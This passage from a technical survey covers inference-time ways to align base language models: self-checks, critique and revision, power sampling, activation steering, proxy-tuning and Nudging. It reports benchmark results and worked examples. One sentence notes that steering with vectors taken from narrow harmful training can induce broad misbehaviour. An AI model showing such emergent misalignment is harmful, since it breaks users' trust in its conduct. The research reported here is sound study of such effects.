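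### A simpler check on a newer base model

*Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) checks the text without a tree search. Every 32 tokens, the method pauses, adds a short prompt about whether the text so far is harmless or harmful, and compares the model's probabilities for those two words. If "harmful" is more probable, the software returns to the last checkpoint that passed and generates again. Otherwise, it removes the added prompt and continues.

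With this check, the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 89.7% to 5.6% for the Llama-3.1-8B base model and from 77.5% to 5.9% for the instruction-tuned version. Phan and colleagues found that the base model separated harmful from harmless text reasonably well, though it is only slightly larger than the LLaMA 7B that judged its own text with close to chance accuracy. So a model doesn't have to be very large to judge well, at least for recognising plainly harmful text.

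Phan and colleagues report no loss on ordinary tasks. But a low attack success rate doesn't make a base model a good assistant, because an irrelevant continuation also counts as safe. They also trained a small network to predict how many checks a request needs, which required examples of harmful and harmless requests.

### Critique and revision

A model can also finish its answer, criticise it and write a better one. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with lists of 10 or 12 written principles. The model first answers with the principles in its prompt. It then rates its answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and if any rating is below 3, it writes a critique followed by a revised answer.

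The team used two sets of 500 prompts, each with its own list of principles. GPT-4.1 scored every answer on every principle, and the table shows the percentage of these scores that indicated a violation. "Before" refers to the first answer, which was already written with the principles in the prompt.

| Model | First set, before | First set, after | Second set, before | Second set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
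| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.7 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 6.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.0 | 2.9 | 13.8 | 7.7 |

Fifty recruited people agreed with GPT-4.1 on 81% to 89% of decisions about whether an answer violated a principle, about as often as they agreed with each other. Bell and colleagues chose principles that the models had not been trained to follow, such as including a historical parallel from outside the West, so the results mostly measure compliance with unusual instructions rather than ordinary safety. With GPT-4.1 mini, the method had no effect on grade-school mathematics and lowered accuracy on a broad knowledge test by less than two points.

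The rating step prevents unnecessary revisions. Bell and colleagues compared Reflect with a version of Self-Refine, an earlier method that revises repeatedly. On the first list of principles, full Self-Refine reduced violations to 1.4% and Reflect reduced them to 3.5%, but Self-Refine used 28 times as many tokens as a single answer, compared with 5 times for Reflect. On a list that asked only for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the first answers violated 0.27% of the principles. Reflect lowered this to 0.20%, while Self-Refine raised it to 0.53%.

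Research on reasoning has found a similar limit. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) reviews studies in which models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside checks and sometimes did worse after trying. The models had more trouble finding mistakes than repairing them. A written principle probably makes mistakes easier to find by naming what to look for. However, all of Bell and colleagues' models had already been through labelled training, and a base model may not reliably follow an instruction to criticise its answer.

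### Power sampling: using probability instead of a judge

Power sampling has no judge. It relies on the tendency of correct answers to be more probable under the model than wrong ones, although *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that the benefit of choosing probable answers varies with the model and the task. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed drawing whole answers from

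$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ this is the original model. Karan and Du mostly used $\alpha = 4$, so an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature also favours probable text, but it acts on one token at a time and ignores what comes later. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show the difference with a toy model that adds 2 and 2. The model begins by planning with probability 0.4 or guessing with probability 0.6. A plan leads to the right answer 95% of the time and a guess 55% of the time. The four complete paths therefore have these probabilities:

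| Path | Original model | Power sampling, $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plan, right answer | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Plan, wrong answer | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Guess, right answer | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Guess, wrong answer | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Sampling at the equivalent low temperature, 0.25, makes the model guess 83.5% of the time because guessing is the more likely first step. This sampling raises overall accuracy only from 71% to 74%. Power sampling reaches 86% because the most probable complete path begins with a plan.

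Computing the sum in the formula is impossible for the same reason as computing $Z(x)$ in RLHF. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two answers. The sampler picks a random position in the current text $y$ and rewrites everything after it to get a new text $y'$. It accepts the new text with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)^\alpha\, q(y \mid y')}{\pi(y \mid x)^\alpha\, q(y' \mid y)}\right\}$$

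where $q(y' \mid y)$ is the chance of proposing $y'$ from $y$. The $q$ terms correct for the fact that the sampler proposes some texts more often than others. The sampler extends the answer in blocks of 192 tokens and tries ten rewrites after each block.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on mathematics problems, using the same models. The first three columns give accuracy in percent, and the last gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

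| Model and method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Coding (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
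| Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

On Qwen, power sampling came close to GRPO in mathematics and beat it in coding, which GRPO's training had not covered. The Phi comparison is less informative, since GRPO barely improved Phi-3.5-mini's mathematics and made its coding worse, and the model is instruction-tuned. A low temperature alone accounts for 13 of the 21 points Qwen gained in mathematics. Gains may be smaller on harder problems, as with the AIME problems in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

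AlpacaEval is the only test of general helpfulness here, and Qwen gained just 1.5 points on it. GRPO training on mathematics also isn't meant to produce an assistant, so these results don't show how power sampling compares with RLHF.

### Faster samplers

Karan and Du estimate that their sampler generates 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The slowdown can be much greater, because the rewrites must run one after another. Three methods from 2026 reduce it.

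Ji and colleagues generate short continuations from several candidates and use the continuations' probabilities to estimate where each candidate leads. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this cut the time per mathematics problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) writes 64 answers in parallel, and at intervals copies the ones that best fit the target distribution and drops the rest. On Qwen2.5-7B, this took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 28 times for the original sampler, though the processor still has to compute all 64 answers. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) rewrites only near tokens where the model is uncertain and skips blocks where it is nearly sure throughout. It ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original sampler.

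With the three methods, Qwen2.5-7B scored between 70.8% and 71.5% on MATH500, about the same as with the original sampler. The coding results are harder to compare because differences in test set-up can change scores by more than a sampler improves them. Using ordinary sampling from the same base model, Azizi and colleagues measured 64.0% on HumanEval, while Karan and Du measured 32.9%.

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that these samplers don't reach the power distribution with realistic amounts of computation. In practice, they keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest. A much simpler procedure, which keeps the 4 most probable of 16 partial answers every 64 tokens, scored 70.0% on MATH500 with the Qwen base model, compared with 70.6% for Azizi and colleagues' method.

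Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to match the power distribution more closely. This worked well on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, but the base model's answers became far too short. Every added token lowers the probability of an answer, and the exponent $\alpha$ magnifies the difference between short and long answers. If each token has probability 0.8, a 10-token answer is about 9 times as probable as a 20-token one, and about 7,500 times as probable when $\alpha$ is 4. The approximate samplers avoid this problem because they don't match the power distribution exactly.

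### Likely answers and good answers

Power sampling makes a model's likely outputs even more likely, but these may not be the outputs people value. Talwar and colleagues show that the power distribution is the RLHF optimum when the reward is $\beta(\alpha - 1)\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so the model's own log-probability takes the place of human preference.

Power sampling can go wrong by lowering the probability of an answer that RLHF would raise. In the earlier two-answer example, RLHF raised the frog story's probability from 20% to 65%, but power sampling with $\alpha = 4$ would lower it from the same 20% to 0.4%.

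Mistakes on a mathematics problem are spread over many wrong answers, so the one right answer can easily be the most probable. This isn't guaranteed for everyday requests. Guo and colleagues add that uncertainty in open-ended conversation often comes from a choice of style rather than a decision that could go wrong, which weakens the case for concentrating on uncertain tokens. Ji and colleagues warn that sharpening could strengthen a base model's biases and hazardous knowledge as effectively as its mathematics. They recommend using it on models that have already had careful safety filtering or instruction tuning.

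## Can values be steered by editing a model's internal activations?

Unlike prompting, self-evaluation and power sampling, activation steering directly edits a model's activations while it writes. Whoever runs the model can make these edits and adjust their strength. The hard part is finding a direction in the activations that corresponds to a value such as helpfulness and to little else.

### Subtracting one average from another

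The simplest steering vector is a difference between two averages. Someone collects answers that show the wanted behaviour and answers that don't, runs the model over both sets, and records the activations at one layer. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, give the vector as

$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h$$

where $H^+$ holds the activations from the wanted answers and $H^-$ those from the unwanted ones. During generation, the software replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha w$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength.

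Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first rises with the helpfulness of the text and the second with its formality. Two helpful answers have the activations (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two unhelpful answers have (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The steering vector is the difference, (3, 1). If the model reaches the activation (2, 2) while answering a new question, steering with $\alpha = 1$ changes it to (5, 3). If each extra point of helpfulness adds 0.5 to the logit of a helpful opening word, that logit rises by 1.5, which multiplies the word's odds by about 4.5.

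The edit also makes the text more formal, because the helpful examples happened to be more formal than the unhelpful ones. Real activations have thousands of numbers, few with such a clear meaning, so it is much harder to see what else a vector contains.

Two well-known methods, contrastive activation addition (CAA) and inference-time intervention (ITI), originally took their directions from labelled examples. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes where each method acts in the model. CAA adds its vector to the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs. ITI edits only selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Both methods need far fewer labels than RLHF, but someone still has to know which examples show the wanted behaviour.

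### How AlignEZ makes its own examples

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment, Simplified*, removed the labels with a method called AlignEZ, in which the base model writes both kinds of example:

1. For each question, the model describes a helpful agent and a harmful agent. The helpful one might be clear and relevant, the harmful one vague and misleading.
2. The model answers the question twice, once with each description in its prompt.
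3. The software drops pairs of answers whose activations are nearly the same, since a base model doesn't always follow the description.
4. At each layer, the software subtracts the harmful answer's activation from the helpful answer's. It then applies a singular value decomposition to these differences, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the differences each one accounts for.

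The team wrote the prompt templates and adapted them slightly to the task. For writing, the two agents are "creative" and "dull and boring".

AlignEZ then edits the activations separately for each question. It picks the five layers where the question's activation overlaps most with the directions. At each of these layers it goes through the directions one at a time, and for each direction $\theta$ it changes the activation $x$ as follows:

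$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, g(\langle x, \theta \rangle)\, \theta$$

The inner product $\langle x, \theta \rangle$ measures how much of $\theta$ the activation contains. To remove harmful content, AlignEZ sets $\alpha$ to −1 and uses ReLU for $g$, which turns negative numbers into zero. To add helpful content, it sets $\alpha$ to 1 and uses tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. AlignEZ uses the directions that point the same way as the question's activation for removal and the others for addition.

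With $\theta = (1, 0)$ and $x = (3, 1)$, removal gives (0, 1) and addition gives roughly (4, 1). With $x = (-3, 1)$, removal changes nothing and addition gives roughly (−4, 1). So addition strengthens the activation's existing component along $\theta$, whether positive or negative, whereas an ordinary steering vector always pushes the same way. A singular value decomposition doesn't determine which end of a direction is the helpful one, so the rule as written exaggerates differences between the two agents but doesn't guarantee a push towards the helpful side.

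The examples are also noisy. Adila and colleagues scored them with a separate reward model, used only for this check. Across four kinds of task, the helpful answer scored higher than the harmful one in 56% to 70% of pairs from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and in 59% to 72% of pairs from an 8-billion-parameter one. Random labels would give 50%. Generating more examples doesn't solve this, because their quality and variety fell as the number grew.

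### AlignEZ compared with the base model

Adila and colleagues tested four base models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on four tasks. Three of the tasks (mathematics and coding, commonsense reasoning, and writing) came from just-eval-instruct, the collection built to test URIAL, and the fourth consisted of harmful requests. For each of the 16 combinations of model and task, GPT-4 compared the edited model's answers with those of the unedited base model. The net win is the percentage of the edited model's answers that GPT-4 judged better minus the percentage it judged worse.

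| Method | Uses labelled preferences | Combinations with a gain | Mean net win | Worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITI | Yes | 75% | 3.6 | −15.5 | 17.0 |
| CAA | Yes | 56.3% | 7.4 | −11.6 | 44.2 |
| AlignEZ | No | 87.5% | 7.2 | −2.2 | 19.9 |

AlignEZ is the most consistent of these methods, though CAA has a slightly higher average. CAA did very well on some combinations of task and model, such as mathematics and coding with the two largest models, but made results worse on others. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels, because the vectors for CAA and ITI came from a general set of helpful and harmless conversations, while AlignEZ could use descriptions written for each kind of task.

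All these figures measure improvement over a base model, not over an RLHF model. A base model is easy to improve on, and a net win of 7.2 points is modest. On harmful requests, GPT-4 judged the edited 12-billion-parameter model better in 4% of cases and worse in 3%, so the edit usually made no difference. The comparison also leaves out base models given a short prompt, although URIAL, which uses such a prompt, had brought some base models close to their tuned versions on the same collection.

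In one experiment, researchers steered a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model towards helpfulness, harmlessness and humour at once, and compared it with Meta's RLHF-tuned version, which they prompted for the same three qualities. Three reward models gave the steered base model higher scores. This is weak evidence of general alignment, because the experiment covers one small model and relies on automatic scores, and one of the three qualities was humour. The researchers could trade humour against either of the other qualities, but had little separate control over helpfulness and harmlessness, whose directions overlapped.

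AlignEZ may be more useful as an addition to a small amount of labelled training. Adila and colleagues trained a Mistral-7B base model with DPO on only 1% of a preference dataset, then applied AlignEZ. When GPT-4 compared outputs with those of the base model, the resulting model did as well as one trained on 25% of the data. This was tested on only one model and dataset, but if the result holds elsewhere, steering could replace much of the preference data. On two arithmetic tests, AlignEZ improved DeepSeek-R1 models by only 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

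### SDA: steering the output probabilities

The same subtraction works on the model's output. Xia and Deng (2026), in *SDA*, run the model twice at every token, once with only the user's question and once with a written instruction added, such as a request to be helpful and honest. If $P_1$ is the model's distribution without the instruction and $P_2$ the one with it, the new score for each token is

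$$\log P_2 + k\,a\,(\log P_2 - \log P_1)$$

The difference in brackets plays the part of the steering vector. It shows what the instruction changed, and SDA pushes further in that direction. The constant $k$ is fixed, but $a$ depends on the question. Before the real answer, the model writes a trial answer and GPT-4.1 gives it a score $S$ of up to 100. Then

$$a = 2\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{\,1-100/S}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

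A perfect trial answer gives $a = 0$, so the model simply follows the instruction. A score of 50 gives $a = 0.46$, and a score of 20 gives $a = 0.96$.

Suppose only two next tokens are possible, and the instruction raises the probability of the better one from 20% to 40%. With $k = 1$ and a trial score of 50, SDA raises it to 51%. SDA also lowers the temperature at tokens where the instruction makes a large difference, which makes the favoured token even more likely.

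Xia and Deng tested eight models with GPT-4.1 as the judge. They report average net wins of 64.4% for helpfulness, 30% for honesty and 11.5% for harmlessness. The helpfulness and honesty figures exclude questions on which the original model wrote gibberish. Including those questions lowers the figures to 61.2% and 28.4%.

These gains are far larger than AlignEZ's, but they were measured on models that had already been through further training. Xia and Deng call them base models, but they are chat versions of Llama 2, Vicuna models and models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The main comparison is with the same model without the instruction, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the extra push from the benefit of the instruction itself. GPT-4.1 both sets the strength of the push and judges the results, which may favour the kinds of answer it tends to score highly. SDA also needs a stronger model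 to score every trial answer, so it relies on earlier alignment work much as DRPO's prompt search does. Its advantage is that it needs only output probabilities, not access to activations.

### Is steering better than asking?

A user who wants a model to behave differently can usually just tell it to, so steering has to be compared with prompting. *AxBench* compared the two on 500 concepts, using instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Wu and colleagues built a steering vector from 144 synthetic examples and used it to steer the model towards the concept while it answered ordinary requests. An LLM judge scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for relevance to the request and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero.

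Prompting averaged 0.894, with a language model writing the prompt for each concept. The best steering method, which uses a trained vector, averaged 0.543, and the plain difference of means averaged 0.239. With every method, increasing the strength made the answers less relevant to the request.

The difference of means did very well at recognising the concept in a text. Given one text with the concept and one without, it scored the one with the concept higher about 94% of the time. So a direction can detect a concept well without being a good way to produce it. The tanh rule in AlignEZ and the strength setting in CAA are both based on the assumption that a direction good at one is also good at the other.

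Vectors from sparse autoencoders did even worse, averaging 0.165. A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into many separate features without labelled data. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the test was unfair to sparse autoencoders. Using a supervised procedure to choose and label the features, they reached scores close to those of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights. But LoRA averaged only 0.615 in *AxBench*, and their procedure again requires labelled data.

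Many of the *AxBench* concepts are narrow topics, not values. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested targets closer to values, at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to express autonomy. The next level specifies a manner, such as describing decisions as the speaker's own choice, and the most detailed level requires particular wording, such as the term "self-authored". The table gives average scores for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on a scale of 0 to 4, again combining the target, relevance and fluency. The trained vector comes from RePS, which fits it to preference pairs.

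| Target | No steering | Prompt | Difference of means | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad trait | 1.19 | 2.96 | 3.00 | 3.02 |
| Manner of expressing it | 1.18 | 3.21 | 2.85 | 2.72 |
| Particular wording | 0.07 | 3.12 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| All targets | 0.81 | 3.10 | 1.98 | 2.56 |

Steering works as well as prompting for broad traits. It fails on exact wording, probably because one required phrase has little effect on activations averaged over many answers. Helpfulness and caution are broad traits, so this is more promising for alignment than the *AxBench* scores suggest. However, both papers steered instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow prompts. Steering might compare better with prompting in base models, which follow instructions less reliably, but neither paper tested this.

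### Learning to steer from prompts

If prompting works better, one way to improve steering is to copy a prompt's effect on the activations. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured this effect by running models over the same answer with and without a prompt that asks for a trait, then subtracting one set of activations from the other. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. Ordinary steering adds a vector with the same strength at every token, so it cannot reproduce this pattern.

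Their method, prompt steering replacement (PSR), lets the activation set the strength:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, \max(0,\; h \cdot u + b)\, z$$

Here $z$ is the steering direction, and $u$ and $b$ set the steering strength at each token. In the most successful version, PSR acts at every layer, and training adjusts these parameters to match the steered activations to the prompted ones as closely as possible. This resembles context distillation, except that the model's weights stay fixed and the prompt's effect goes into a small removable component.

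With the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, PSR scored 0.871 on *AxBench*, compared with 0.731 for prompting. With the larger Gemma model, it scored 1.120, compared with 1.075. PSR also made three other models express personality traits more strongly than prompting did when the answers were equally coherent.

PSR was less successful with instructions about format. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model followed 85.7% of these when they were in the prompt, but only 71.9% with the best steering. On three smaller models, the best version of PSR came within four points of prompting or slightly beat it. Steering falls short partly because some instructions include details that a single direction can't specify. A direction might represent dividing an answer into sections, for example, but not how many. Combining prompting and steering worked better than either one alone, with the 9-billion-parameter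 Gemma model following up to 93.1% of instructions.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, casts doubt on the *AxBench* result. It compared 23 methods, including PSR, on the same two Gemma models. It measured how strongly the concept was expressed, as well as side effects in areas including fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. Any activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also caused larger side effects on average.

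In the 2-billion-parameter model, PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points on a scale from 0 to 2, while prompting raised it by 0.96. But PSR also lowered relevance to the user's request by 0.48 points, compared with 0.11 for prompting. Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering when someone wants a very strong effect and can accept the side effects, because its strength is adjustable. Learned vectors generally had a better balance of effect and side effects than those computed directly from averages, which take the least compute.

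### Why steering has side effects

In the two-number example, steering towards helpfulness also made the text more formal. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, measure such unintended changes as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f \cdot (x - h))^2\big]$$

where $h$ is the activation before steering, $x$ is the activation afterwards, and the average covers all feature directions $f$ other than the target. If formality is the only such feature, the vector (3, 1) shifts it by 1 when $\alpha = 1$ and by 2 when $\alpha = 2$. The collateral damage rises from 1 to 4, so doubling the strength quadruples it.

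Nguyen and colleagues use a model's activations on ordinary text to estimate which directions are harmful to disturb, then look for the edit that reaches the target with the least collateral damage. Earlier methods in effect treat all directions as equally harmful to disturb. In a real model, features overlap and often occur together, so a push of the same size can do much more harm in one direction than in another. When the team steered a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at different strengths, collateral damage and accuracy had a correlation below −0.9 on each of six standard tests.

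Feng and colleagues found a similar mixture inside a single attention head. They tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on yes-or-no questions. It scored 70.5% without steering and 71.6% with ITI. They then steered one number of the head's activation at a time. Steering some numbers raised accuracy and steering others lowered it, and steering the best one alone gave 74.5%. Choosing the best of about 32 numbers exaggerates the benefit, but the mixed results show that a vector covering the whole head steers useful and harmful parts together.

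Yang and colleagues found that weak steering occasionally raised scores on unrelated tests, and that reversing the direction removed these gains or turned them into losses. So the changes come from what the direction contains, not just from disturbing the model. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that steering with vectors derived from narrow harmful training can also produce broad misbehaviour.

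### Directions that don't stay put

A steering vector that works in one language may fail in another. Yang and colleagues built vectors from English examples and tested them on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller Gemma model, the difference-of-means method kept only 46% of its overall benefit, while PSR kept 92% and prompting kept all of it. The difference-of-means vectors still introduced the concept about as often as in English, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant. A steering vector therefore needs testing in each language people will use with the model.

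The best layer to steer can change within one answer. *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) tracked how closely each layer's activations matched the vectors for two traits while a Llama model wrote. The traits matched best at different layers, and these layers shifted as the answer went on. Most methods fix their layers in advance. AlignEZ chooses layers for each question but doesn't change them during the answer.

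An assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless in the same answer, so steering also has to work on several values at once. When Wicaksana and colleagues averaged the difference-of-means vectors for several traits and added the result to the Llama model, increasing the strength barely changed any of the traits. Their own method keeps the vectors separate and adds each one at the layer that currently suits it best. This method had the strongest effect in 21 of 28 tests across two models and two ways of making the vectors. But with difference-of-means vectors on a Mistral model, it moved one of the seven traits slightly in the wrong direction.

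## Can alignment be borrowed from a model that already has it?

Activation steering needs new directions for each model, because the numbers in one network's activations don't correspond to those in another's. Probabilities over words are easier to transfer. Developers often release a small model in two versions, one from before labelled training and one from after, and the difference between their predictions shows what the labels changed. Several methods apply that difference to the predictions of a larger base model. Others reuse a reward model, a model trained to correct other models' answers, or a set of weight changes. Each approach uses labels paid for once to align other models.

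### From the RLHF optimum to a difference of logits

Let $\pi_S$ be a small base model and $\pi_S^+$ its aligned version. If training reached the RLHF optimum, $\pi_S^+$ equals $\pi_S$ multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by $Z(x)$. Dividing both sides by $\pi_S$ gives

$$\frac{\pi_S^+(y \mid x)}{\pi_S(y \mid x)} = \frac{\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)}$$

The two small models therefore contain the reward, up to a factor that is the same for every answer to a question. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use this ratio as the reward for a larger base model $\pi_L$:

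$$\tilde{\pi}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_L(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_S^+(y \mid x)}{\pi_S(y \mid x)}$$

The method is called emulated fine-tuning because it imitates the result of tuning the large model. It also works with small models that had only instruction tuning, because any pair of models defines a reward in this way.

Making the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 would again require an impossible sum. Mitchell and colleagues instead apply the formula to one token at a time, where the sum covers only the vocabulary. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding logits, so the new logits are

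$$z = z_L + (z_S^+ - z_S)$$

Like low-temperature sampling, this shortcut ignores what is likely to follow each token. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) use the same formula in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* and call it proxy-tuning. They took it from earlier work that adds the logits of an "expert" model and subtracts those of an "anti-expert".

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. Here is a version with invented numbers and a vocabulary of only three tokens:

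| Next token | Large base | Small base | Small aligned | Small aligned ÷ small base | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.76 |
| Beijing | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.21 |
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The large base model gives the highest probability to the year of birth, which doesn't answer the question. The small aligned model gives the highest probability to the wrong city. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the ratios gives 0.90, 0.25 and 0.04, and dividing each by their sum gives the last column. Paris now has the highest probability, because the ratio lowers the year's probability and the large model has better information about cities.

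### How much of the gap does proxy-tuning close?

Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models to guide the 70-billion-parameter base model. The table compares the result with Meta's chat models. All figures are percentages, and higher is better except for toxic answers.

| Test | 7B chat | 70B base | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
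| Grade-school mathematics | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic answers | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

On average, proxy-tuning closed 88.1% of the gap between the base and chat models at 70 billion parameters and 91.1% at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it closed about 97% of the gap on open-ended instructions but only 53% in mathematics. It did better than the chat model on written TruthfulQA answers, which raises the average. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's weights unchanged may preserve more of its knowledge.

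Code was even harder for proxy-tuning. When Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter code model as the expert, the proxy-tuned 70B model solved 70.7% of one set of Python problems, against 68.9% for the small expert alone and 89.2% for a directly tuned 70B model. On another set it did worse than the small expert. The small pair can only pass on what a small model learned in training. As in the experiments on the superficial alignment hypothesis, style transfers well and reasoning skill less well.

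Mitchell and colleagues found a similar division in three model families, with GPT-4 as the judge. Combining a large base model with a small model's tuning achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy from replacing a small aligned model with a large one. The reverse combination, a small base model with a large model's tuning, mostly improved helpfulness. The factual scores are rough, because GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, although the team's own check of 30 disagreements found GPT-4 correct in 77% of them.

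### Costs and limits of adding logits

Each new token requires one run of the large model and one of each small model. To speed this up, Mitchell and colleagues let the small aligned model propose several tokens, which the two base models then check together. This made generation nearly 2.5 times as fast without changing the output. They also trained two small models with DPO, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and mixed their logit differences. A user can adjust this mix during use without further training.

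Subtracting the small base model appears to matter. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025) describes an attempt to mix a safety-tuned 1.1-billion-parameter model directly into the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. The answers became much less useful when the small model had a high weight, and a low weight added too little safety. Direct mixing brings in the small model's gaps in knowledge along with its caution, and subtracting its base version cancels some of the effect of those gaps.

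The simple formula also needs all three models to share a vocabulary, since it adds scores token by token. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by converting each model's predictions about tokens into predictions about bytes, the units in which computers store text. The paper used a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 pair to guide the base version of Llama-3.1-8B:

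| Test | Llama-3.1-8B base | OLMo 2 1B, aligned | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 0.9 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The combination is far better than either model at mathematics and knowledge questions. On open-ended requests it only matches the aligned model, which is an eighth of its size, so the larger base model added nothing that the judge rewarded. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) applies the same sum with a small reasoning model to get long chains of reasoning from a much larger model.

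The ratio of aligned to unaligned probabilities can also strengthen a model that already has preference training. The RLHF optimum keeps some of the starting model's habits, as in the earlier frog example. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses the token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. It considers only tokens the DPO model finds reasonably likely, because a ratio of two tiny probabilities is unreliable. Across 24 combinations of models and datasets, this method won between 52% and 89% of comparisons with emulated fine-tuning.

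### Nudging: help only where the base model is unsure

Base and aligned models agree on most tokens, so combining their logits at every position wastes much of the computation. In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) found that the base model's uncertainty is an easily computed sign of where to use the aligned model. In one test, the base model's most likely token had a probability below 0.5 at 11% of positions. These positions included more than 80% of those where the aligned model's choice was outside the base model's top three.

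Nudging lets the large base model write until the probability of its most likely next token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small aligned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues from there. In one example, the task was to work out how many of 43 pupils did not make a basketball team that took 26. On its own, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model immediately gave the wrong number. With Nudging, a 13-billion-parameter chat model supplied the opening "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", and the base model then worked through the steps and reached 17.

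Fei and colleagues tested three model families on 11 reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, with no examples in the prompt. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Large base and small aligned model | Large base alone | Small aligned alone | Nudging | Large aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
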